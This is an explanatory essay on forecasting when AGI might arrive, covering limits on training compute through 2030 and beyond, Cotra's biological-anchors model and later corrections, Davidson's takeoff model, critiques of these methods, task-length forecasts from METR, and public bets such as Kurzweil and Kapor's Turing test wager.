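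AI developers could also use more of their existing chips for training. In 2025, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and development and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that in 2024 most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Moving chips from these uses to the final run could keep training compute growing fivefold annually for a year or two, even if the total stock grew more slowly. Developers could also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half.

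But companies also need those chips to serve customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported in *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that sells tokens has a strong reason not to take chips away from its customers for a training run that may disappoint.

The supply of chips was still growing quickly in late 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, twice as many as in the previous quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple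 its 2025 budget.

There are some signs of strain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors. Growth in newly sold computing power has also slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

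### The limits on a run in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concludes that a training run of 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used, will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. The analysis dates from when the H100 was the best chip available, and it assumes that one developer can get only 10–40% of the relevant power or chips for a single run.

| Constraint | Largest run it allows by 2030 (FLOP) |
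|---|---|
| Power at one campus, 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power spread over many sites, 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production, including packaging and memory | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays between steps of the calculation | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Power is likely to run short first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the run needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed 24-fold, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

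Later estimates are similar or higher. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI project 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. If the trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, according to the extrapolation quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By comparison, OpenAI's entire fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A developer could avoid the limits of one local grid by spreading the run over many sites, and Epoch AI expects the data links between them to be a smaller problem than the power supply.

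Chip production allows a somewhat larger run. The central estimate is 100 million H100-equivalents for one run, almost seven times the world's stock in January 2026, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The bottlenecks are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The last limit in the table, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, arises because each update to the model has to finish before the next can begin, and processing more data in each update brings diminishing returns past a certain point.

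Somebody would still have to pay for such a run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. In its conservative scenario, disappointing progress leaves investment at $30 billion, while in the aggressive one, investors expect widespread automation and pay $1 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, projects runs 1,000 times larger than the largest at that time. Reaching 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 takes a 400-fold increase over Grok 4, or about threefold a year. If no run has exceeded Grok 4's training compute by the end of 2026, it would take 4.5-fold growth a year after that. So 2e29 FLOP still looks possible, but it is closer to an optimistic forecast than a safe one.

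### After 2030

Production of AI chips has grown much faster than chip production as a whole because it took over factory capacity that used to make phone processors. AI chips already fill around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. 80,000 Hours points out that after one more doubling there will be little capacity left to take over, and growth will depend on new factories. Those need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and the only supplier is the Dutch company ASML. Even at maximum output, ASML might support growth in world chip production of only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, available compute would grow by about 50% a year, whereas it now triples each year.

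Construction times also suggest that growth in computing power will slow. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up in steps, checking the returns from each before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, and these delays add up. On the mid-2025 trend, one company would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. With the delays, that would happen around 2035.

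On that trend, OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, but its budget has since tripled in one year. The forecast slowdown hasn't yet reached OpenAI, though the longest delays apply only to investments of around $300 billion.

The main argument against a slowdown is that trillions of dollars in AI revenue would pay for a way around the bottlenecks. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the usual price. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over five years and could invest far more. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, and robots might eventually speed up construction further. These arguments are more convincing for power than for chips, because higher electricity prices can get new plants built within a few years, while ASML's chipmaking machines are exceptionally hard to make. Even in Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, investment growth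 falls to 30% a year after 2030, so the disagreement is largely about how much gets built before growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that slower compute growth could delay some abilities by years.

Figures for the mid-2040s can only be extrapolations. Starting from 2e29 FLOP in 2030, fifteen years of 50% annual growth would allow a run of about 9e31 FLOP. If spending stopped growing and only chips improved, by 30% a year, the figure would be 1e31. If compute kept tripling every year, it would be 3e36, but with chips improving at the same 30%, the cluster would cost hundreds of times the world's current annual output, which only an economy already transformed by AI could pay for.

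The starting point is uncertain too, because the power limit for a run spread over many sites ranges from 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. This widens the range for 2045 to between 1e30 and 1e33 FLOP. A run near 1e32 FLOP would also reach the latency wall of today's hardware, so developers would need faster networks or new ways of dividing up the work.

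## From a compute requirement to a date

To turn a compute requirement into a date, forecasters look for the year in which the compute a developer can afford overtakes the compute AGI needs. Nobody knows the requirement, so they spread their probability over many possible values. They then project effective compute for each year from spending, chip prices and better methods:

**probability by a given year = share of the possible requirements below that year's effective compute**

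This is only the probability that enough compute will exist. Someone still has to build the system, and the forecasts below are not all about the same system.

### A date for each anchor

Ajeya Cotra assumed in 2020 that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double every two and a half years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy's output, and then grow only as fast as that economy. A dollar would buy twice as much computation every two and a half years. Better methods would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until it reached a floor two to five orders of magnitude below its 2020 value.

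These assumptions are enough for a rough version of her forecast. AlphaStar's training got about 1e17 FLOP per dollar. With prices halving twice by 2025, $1 billion would then buy 4e26 FLOP, close to the 5e26 that xAI used for Grok 4 that year. By 2040, spending would be $64 billion and a run would reach 1.6e30 FLOP. For the medium-horizon anchor, better methods would by then have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1,000, the most she assumes they can, so the run would be equivalent to 1.6e33 FLOP with 2020 methods. The anchor's median requirement is 3e34 FLOP, about 18 times as much, and growth in spending and cheaper chips would close that gap in about five years. The same arithmetic gives a year for each anchor.

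| Anchor | Weight | Year its median requirement becomes affordable | Running total of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2028 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 2036 | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 2044 | 35% |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 2045 | 65% |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 2063 | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 2078 | 90% |

The jump from 35% to 65% in a single year is artificial, because the table treats each anchor as one number. Cotra gave each anchor a wide distribution, so her actual curve rises smoothly. Half of the medium-horizon anchor's probability, for example, lies above 3e34 FLOP. Her full model gave a probability of about 46% by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her inputs with the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. Her own median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022.

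### Twelve orders of magnitude

The date depends heavily on the growth rate. Scott Alexander works through the consequences in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). GPT-3 took roughly 1e23 FLOP in 2020, and he puts the distance to AGI in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed to cover it is:

**years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)**

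Alexander says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which gives 21.6 years and a date of about 2042. Her median was later because she didn't expect such fast growth to last. From 2025, her assumptions for the medium-horizon anchor give growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, the product of 1.32 from spending, 1.32 from cheaper chips and 1.41 from better methods. Growth falls to 1.7-fold in 2040, when better methods reach their assumed limit, and to less than 1.4-fold in the late 2040s, when spending reaches 1% of output. This slowdown puts the higher anchors decades away, which makes the median later.

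Epoch AI measured actual growth of 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and 3-fold growth from better methods. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take less than twelve years. Alexander puts Cotra's figure for methods at about 1.3-fold, which leaves about 2.8-fold for physical compute, so the two errors can be corrected separately.

| Correction | Yearly growth | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
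|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Physical compute only | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
| Better methods only | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error came from algorithmic progress, which supports Alexander's conclusion that this was Cotra's main mistake. He thinks she was close on spending and chip prices, though she ignored the growing length of training runs.

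Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She started from the rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, about 1.7-fold a year, but chose a slower one. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, and that such a model might need progress on several separate problems at once. Alexander explains the error by arguing that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to gain, and that methods improve faster on hard tasks. That fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer saves more compute at higher levels of performance.

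But the corrected rate is uncertain. If methods improve 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han found for small models, effective compute grows about 5.7-fold a year and the twelve orders of magnitude take 16 years. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's reviewer guessed, they take less than eight. Counting from 2020, the date could be 2036 or late 2027, and the post-mortem doesn't help to choose between them.

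The compute requirement also matters more than Alexander claims. He argues that the choice between Cotra's horizons makes little difference compared with the growth rate, but the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart. That gap takes 12.6 years to cover at the slower growth rate and 6.8 years at the faster one, while correcting the growth rate brings the date forward by about ten years.

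Grok 4 gives a more recent starting point. If methods improved threefold a year from 2020 to mid-2025, its 5e26 FLOP of training compute was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above Cotra's lifetime anchor and about a hundredth of her short-horizon one. If this 2020-equivalent compute then grew 10.7-fold a year, a developer would reach the short-horizon median in mid-2027, the medium-horizon median in autumn 2030 and the long-horizon median in early 2034. These dates assume no slowdown after Grok 4. A year without growth in training compute would delay each by about six months.

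### The report card on Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model (2023) starts from a requirement of 1e36 FLOP with 2022 methods, similar to Cotra's, but lets AI speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes two feedback loops. In one, impressive demonstrations attract investors, who pay for larger training runs; in the other, AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Spending rises sharply at a "wake-up", when everyone realises how much AI could be worth.

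Davidson's target is full economic automation, meaning AI that could do any of the work people were paid for in 2020. It would have to be profitable, and employers would need no more than a year to adapt their work to it. He assumed that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes a hundred times as much effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another ten thousand times. The original model reached full automation around 2040. (Alexander gives its median as 2043, ten years earlier than his figure for Cotra.)

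John Crox updated the model in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). He replaced Davidson's growth rates with ones based on Epoch AI's data and lowered the compute requirement.

| Setting | Davidson | Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the share of chips used for training | 55% a year | 150% a year |
| The same after the wake-up | 110% a year | 150% a year |
| Growth in researchers and compute for software research | 18% a year | 140% a year |
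| Growth in the resources for chip research | 1% a year | 14% a year |
| Requirement with 2022 methods | 1e36 FLOP | 2e32 FLOP |

For software, the model assumes that each doubling of research inputs brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Davidson's 18% annual growth in inputs therefore improves methods by a factor of 1.18^1.25, or about 1.2, each year. Crox needed a factor of 3 to match Epoch AI's measurement, so he raised the growth in inputs to 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Overall, growth in effective compute rose from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. Crox's 2.5-fold figure for Davidson is lower than the 3.6-fold that Alexander gives for both Davidson and Cotra.

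The new growth rates alone move full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The shift might have been larger, but the model caps training at 10% of the world's computing power, and faster growth reaches that cap sooner. The lower requirement alone moves the date to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth in compute and research and worked out three scenarios. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario, 2026 in the aggressive one and around 2035 in the conservative one. The mean is 2030.

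In Crox's runs, lowering the requirement made a bigger difference than Epoch AI's numbers did, so Alexander is wrong to say that those numbers alone bring Davidson's model to 2030. The lower requirement also rests on much weaker evidence. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and that their training was equivalent to about 1e27 FLOP with 2022 methods. He then used Davidson's gap to extrapolate to 100%. The 2.5% is a judgement based on a few tests and interviews, and the gap is a guess from 2023. Crox says the result would change substantially if the true share were 0.25% or 15%.

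The model's projected progress may also be too fast near the end. In the central run, effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude during 2028 and 2029, mostly after full automation. The model includes no delay between discovering a better method and finishing a system that uses it, although training alone can take months. In the comments on *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox also conceded that data centres will very likely cost more than he assumed. He pictured a company spending about half its compute budget on one training run, but GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million in a year when OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute.

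Some of his intermediate predictions can now be checked. In the central scenario, the revenue of the leading AI companies grows three- to tenfold in 2025, and in the aggressive one it grows tenfold or more. It actually grew 4.7-fold, according to 80,000 Hours. In the aggressive scenario, AI can also do every task by the end of 2026, which looks almost certain to be wrong, since AI still can't do most jobs. The central scenario is consistent with events so far, but the corrected date remains untested because AGI hasn't arrived. The 2050 date hasn't been refuted either, though some of the inputs behind it have turned out to be wrong.

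### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, he said, but they know very little about the other two, and an error in either is enough to ruin the forecast.

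In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations a second by about 2010, which he thought was enough for a human-level mind. (Carlsmith's survey gives Moravec's estimate for the brain as ten times higher.) Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but without producing a human-level mind. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Moravec had moved his date to 2040 by 1999, and that by about 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, were predicting AGI in the late 2020s. Their prediction looks much better today, but the same method gave 2010, 2040 and the late 2020s within about twelve years, so it won't deserve much credit if one of those dates turns out to be close.

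Yudkowsky also thinks that the brain's operations are a poor guide to what a computer needs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. It can imitate a thousand parallel steps by taking them in turn, but parallel hardware generally can't speed up a thousand steps that depend on each other. He concludes that a skilled enough designer could build a mind with less computation than the brain uses. That seems likely, but it doesn't help predict when such a designer will appear.

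Alexander replies that Cotra's bet on smooth progress has been right so far. AI has improved mainly through more compute and measurable gains in efficiency, and no new paradigm has overturned the calculation. He regards the reasoning models of 2024 as too small a change to count as one. But he credits Yudkowsky for expecting AGI before 2050, because Yudkowsky had argued that if the existing approach would take that long, somebody would find another one first.

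The post-mortem supports Yudkowsky's argument more than this suggests. Cotra was most wrong about progress in methods, which is one of the two inputs Yudkowsky said nobody could extrapolate. The other, the amount of compute AGI needs, is still unknown.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a later online exchange about the past views of Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind Cotra's report. He blamed the foundation more than Cotra because it had chosen whose work to sponsor and cite. He said his critique was clearly correct in retrospect and had roughly no effect at the foundation. But the critique included no distribution of dates to compare with Cotra's, so it's hard to say how much better a reader would have done by following it.

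The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower objection, which Alexander quotes. He thought Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and that her forecast for algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Moore's law has mattered less than he expected. He was right that one or two guessed inputs could decide the result, but the one that did was algorithmic progress, which he mentioned only as an aside.

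This also makes it easy to fit the model to a date one already believes. One forecaster recalled trying different values in Cotra's spreadsheet around the time it came out and getting a median of about 2030. Another participant replied that if the method gives 2030 as readily as 2050, its users might as well admit that they start from intuition. The forecaster thought the spreadsheet had shaped the intuition instead, but admitted that it was hard to tell.

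Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, criticised the model's false precision. Cotra gave the requirement a wide distribution but used single values for important growth rates, so her final curve was too narrow. With the requirement fixed at twelve orders of magnitude, the growth rates discussed above give dates from 2027 to 2042. Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as today's typical forecast. Using a range of growth rates would have raised that figure and shown which input most needed more research.

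Asking more people would not necessarily have produced a better forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion by 2025. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million to train, which is less than half of Cotra's figure but more than ten times the tournament median.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach doesn't start from the brain, but it puts the compute requirement near Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. With its default inputs, it gives a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Much of the difference from Cotra's dates probably comes from newer data on growth.

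### Ten probabilities in a row

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach a very different conclusion by listing everything that must happen for transformative AGI to be deployed at scale by 2043. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a human costs. They estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiply the probabilities.

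| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
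| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Much of the paper's pessimism comes from its definition of AGI. Without the steps for robots, mass production and possible disasters, the combined probability is 3.8%, which is closer to an estimate of whether AGI will exist at all. The 16% for the cost step comes from the paper's estimate that the brain does 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. Someone who accepts the other figures but thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is enough might put that step at 90%, which would raise the combined probability of the first three steps to 22%.

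The usual objection is that the steps are not independent. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance, all five succeed about 3% of the time. Now suppose each step has a 90% chance if AI starts to automate research early and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the two cases are equally likely, each step still has a 50% chance overall, but all five succeed about 30% of the time.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. Their probabilities are conditional, and they say they considerably raised some of them for that reason, including the chance of building chip factories quickly. They also expect progress towards AGI to make regulation and war more likely. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but they may not have adjusted theirs enough. In the example with a common cause, the second step has an 82% chance once the first has succeeded, and the later ones approach 90%, compared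 with 40%, 16%, 60% and 46% in their estimate.

The step about learning shows why this is difficult. Critics pointed out that thousands of copies of an AI can practise in parallel, and that AI good at research could then solve the problems of robots and manufacturing. Sanders answered that practice in the real world is slow, as self-driving cars have shown, and that an AGI invented in 2038 would have only a few years to learn everything else. That is reasonable for a late AGI, but algorithms that arrive in 2030 would leave thirteen years, and a single figure of 40% has to cover both cases. A result below 1% would require confidence that hardly any early, fast route exists, and methods and compute are too uncertain to justify that confidence.

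### Why the chance is highest before the early 2030s

In the compute-based models, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year depends on how many of the possible compute requirements developers reach for the first time that year, so AGI is not equally likely in every year of the next few decades.

Suppose the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, developers cover about 1.1 orders of magnitude annually, so they have an 11% chance of reaching the requirement in each year. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and the research workforce slows sharply, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven. The yearly chance would then fall to 3–4%.

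Limits on chips and power are one reason to expect a slowdown around 2030, and the supply of researchers is another. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an ever larger workforce. If the workforce keeps growing at such rates, the supply of talented people will eventually run out. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so slower growth in compute would also slow the development of better methods.

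80,000 Hours expects it to become clear between 2028 and 2032 whether AI can get past these limits, either by earning enough to pay for further growth or by doing the research itself. If it can't, the chance of AGI in each later year falls. Barring a major pause, 80,000 Hours gives very rough odds of 40% for transformative AI in the next few years, 30% for a slower route that gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else. It says these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

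The argument affects the shape of the curve more than its height. Someone who is sure that AGI needs 1e38 FLOP with 2020 methods should think it unlikely before 2030, however fast compute grows. The argument is also weaker if what is missing is an idea, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job. More researchers and experiments make such an idea more likely, but there is no reason to expect it at a particular amount of compute.

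### Forecasts from the length of tasks

Some newer forecasts measure progress towards AGI by what AI can do, without estimating the compute needed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times human experts on tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. GPT-2 managed tasks of a few seconds and GPT-4 tasks of a few minutes. By September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours, beyond the range of METR's original tasks. At 80% reliability they managed about three hours. The 50% length doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since.

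Going from three hours to a working month of about 170 hours takes just under six doublings. At four months per doubling, that would happen around August 2028, in line with 80,000 Hours' extrapolation, and growth at the same rate would reach a working year in late 2029. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the dates would be early 2030 and spring 2032. These forecasts are therefore as sensitive to the growth rate as Cotra's, but they require much less further growth.

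They also leave open how long a task AGI must be able to do. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, and models do worse on messy work that needs a lot of background knowledge. METR has found similar rates of improvement on the messier tasks in its collection, but many jobs involve years-long projects with many people, and a model that can do a month of well-defined programming might still manage such projects poorly.

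Cotra's horizon is the length of the trials used in training, while METR measures the length of the tasks a model can do. A model trained mostly on short trials may be able to do much longer tasks. Alexander thinks METR's results rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, because models can already do tasks lasting hours and are not AGI. But by the estimate above, nobody had yet used as much effective compute as that anchor requires.

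The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses task length to estimate how much more effective compute it would take to automate programming, then models how that would speed up AI research. According to 80,000 Hours, the group expects an automated programmer between about 2027 and 2030, and AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. The group estimates that AI has already made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive. If the trend continues, they will be 20 times as productive in 2028, which by the group's modelling is enough for AI progress to start accelerating noticeably.

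Faster programming speeds up only part of an engineer's work. If programming takes half of an engineer's time and becomes ten times faster, the engineer gets less than twice as much done. The group's forecast therefore depends on how much of AI research is programming and how much is running experiments or deciding what to try.

The date also depends on whether each doubling of task length is easier or harder than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months. If each takes 10% more, going from tasks of three hours to tasks of a working year would take about five years, instead of three at a constant pace. A critic who writes as titotal attacked the group's original 2025 model, and *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepted a few mistakes but rejected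 most of the criticism. A few years of measurements fit both a steady exponential and one that is slowly speeding up, so the data can't yet show whether doublings are getting faster. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) said the group planned to revise its dates every quarter.

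## Bets between named people

Nobody can yet check which model has the right date for AGI, but since 2002 several people who disagree about AI have bet on events that come sooner. Most of these bets are about what AI will be able to do by a certain year, and compute matters only as one of the reasons a bettor expects to win.

### Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*, 2002).

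The test is much harder than the five-minute conversation Turing described. Under the rules Kurzweil set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), three judges each chat by text with one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. The rules don't limit the size of the computer.

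Kurzweil's confidence came partly from his hardware forecast. He estimated that the brain performs 2e16 operations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by a thousand connections each and 200 operations a second per connection. He correctly predicted that ordinary silicon chips would reach that speed before 2020. The fastest supercomputers had passed it by 2013, and about 20 H100s can now match it.

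Kurzweil's estimate is 20 times Carlsmith's central figure, mainly because he assumed 200 operations a second for each connection. If each connection carried one spike a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain would perform only 1e14 operations a second. But Kurzweil also thought a machine could manage with much less than his figure. He cited Lloyd Watts's models of parts of the auditory system as evidence that reproducing a brain region's method takes about a thousand times less computation than its neurons could theoretically perform. That would reduce 2e16 to 2e13, a quarter of the speed of an RTX 4090. Byrnes made much the same argument two decades later, with a smaller reduction.

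Kurzweil knew that the software was the harder part. He expected researchers to develop it by reverse-engineering the brain, helped by scanners the size of blood cells that would travel through its capillaries by about 2022 to 2027. Language models were developed without either. If he wins the bet with a language model, he will have been right about the hardware but wrong about how the software would arrive.

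Kurzweil's forecasts for later decades also depend on hardware, but their reasoning is looser. He dates the "singularity", a much larger transformation, to the mid-2040s, when he expects new hardware to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that it is unclear why such a transformation would not happen sooner, and that the calculation uses the flow of new hardware to support a conclusion about the total stock.

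Kapor gave no compute figure, because he didn't think computing power was the obstacle. He argued that people learn mostly from having bodies, senses and emotions, and that they never write most of this knowledge down. He concluded that a clever judge would recognize a machine that had learned by scanning a library. Language models are a fairly direct test of this argument, since they learn mainly from text.

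So far the test is going badly for Kapor. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment in which nearly 500 people chatted with a person and an AI model at the same time, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular human character, and 36% of the time without that instruction. Even without it, people identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 64% of the time, which meets Turing's standard of no more than 70%.

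The bet sets a harder test than the experiment, in which conversations lasted five minutes, or 15 in a repeat, and the questioners were students and people paid to take part online. A judge with two hours can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. If GPT-4.5's rate of 73% somehow held up for two hours, and the judges decided independently, it would fool at least two of three about 82% of the time. At a rate of 36%, that would fall to about 30%. It would also have to pass the ranking test.

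When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman won publicity in 2014 as the first program to pass the Turing test, Kurzweil said it hadn't won him the bet, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. That period doesn't seem to be over, since Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes continuing disagreement over whether language models have passed the test and what it would mean if they had.

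Kurzweil's bet that an AI will pass the Turing test runs until the end of 2029, and short conversations can't settle it. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 they gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass under the bet's rules.

### Seven conditions

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later developed the Direct Approach, thought this was far too high and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven events in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and predicted that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. They offered even odds on the 2026 date, or 3:1 in their own favour on 2030.

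Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on 2030. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, long before either deadline, and both paid Helm-Burger. He accepted the money on the understanding that he might return it if they unexpectedly turned out to be right.

Barnett had by then gone back over the conditions and decided that nearly all of them were easier than he had thought.

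| Condition | Barnett's later view | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | Scores were already on course to pass 90% | Unclear: averages are well above 80%, but the bet requires it in all 57 subjects |
| A training run above 1e30 FLOP, or one costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Lost if compute kept doubling every six months | Probably met on cost, but not on FLOP by any publicly known run |
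| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine | Met, unless the problems had leaked into training data |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Wrong programs could pass its checks | Unclear: developers now mostly report other tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than it sounded | Met in July 2025 |
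| A robot that washes and puts away dishes at nearly human speed | Still a good prediction | Apparently not met |
| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not very far, since most drivers cover more in a lifetime | Apparently not met |

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if two of the events occurred, and the mathematics results alone probably met that condition before 2026. The first sign that they might lose came within months of the offer, in June 2022, when Google's Minerva model raised the best published score on MATH from 6.9% to over 50%. Barnett then downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many needed only simple calculation. He also noticed that the old record came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even then. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2030 bet to 25%, his break-even point at 3:1 odds.

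The second condition is the only one about compute, and its $1 billion threshold is far easier to reach than its 1e30 FLOP threshold. On H100s at 40% utilisation, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would have taken some 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $1 billion at about $2.90 an hour. Allowing for inflation since 2022 raises that break-even price slightly, while lower utilisation during reinforcement learning would reduce it. Whether Grok 4 met the condition therefore depends on the cloud price used. A run of 1e30 FLOP would be 2,000 times larger and cost about $2 trillion at the same price, so the FLOP threshold was never likely to decide whether the condition was met.

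This condition depends on how much developers spend on a training run. A company might spend $1 billion on a model that falls far short of AGI, and Barnett expected spending to keep rising whether or not AGI was close.

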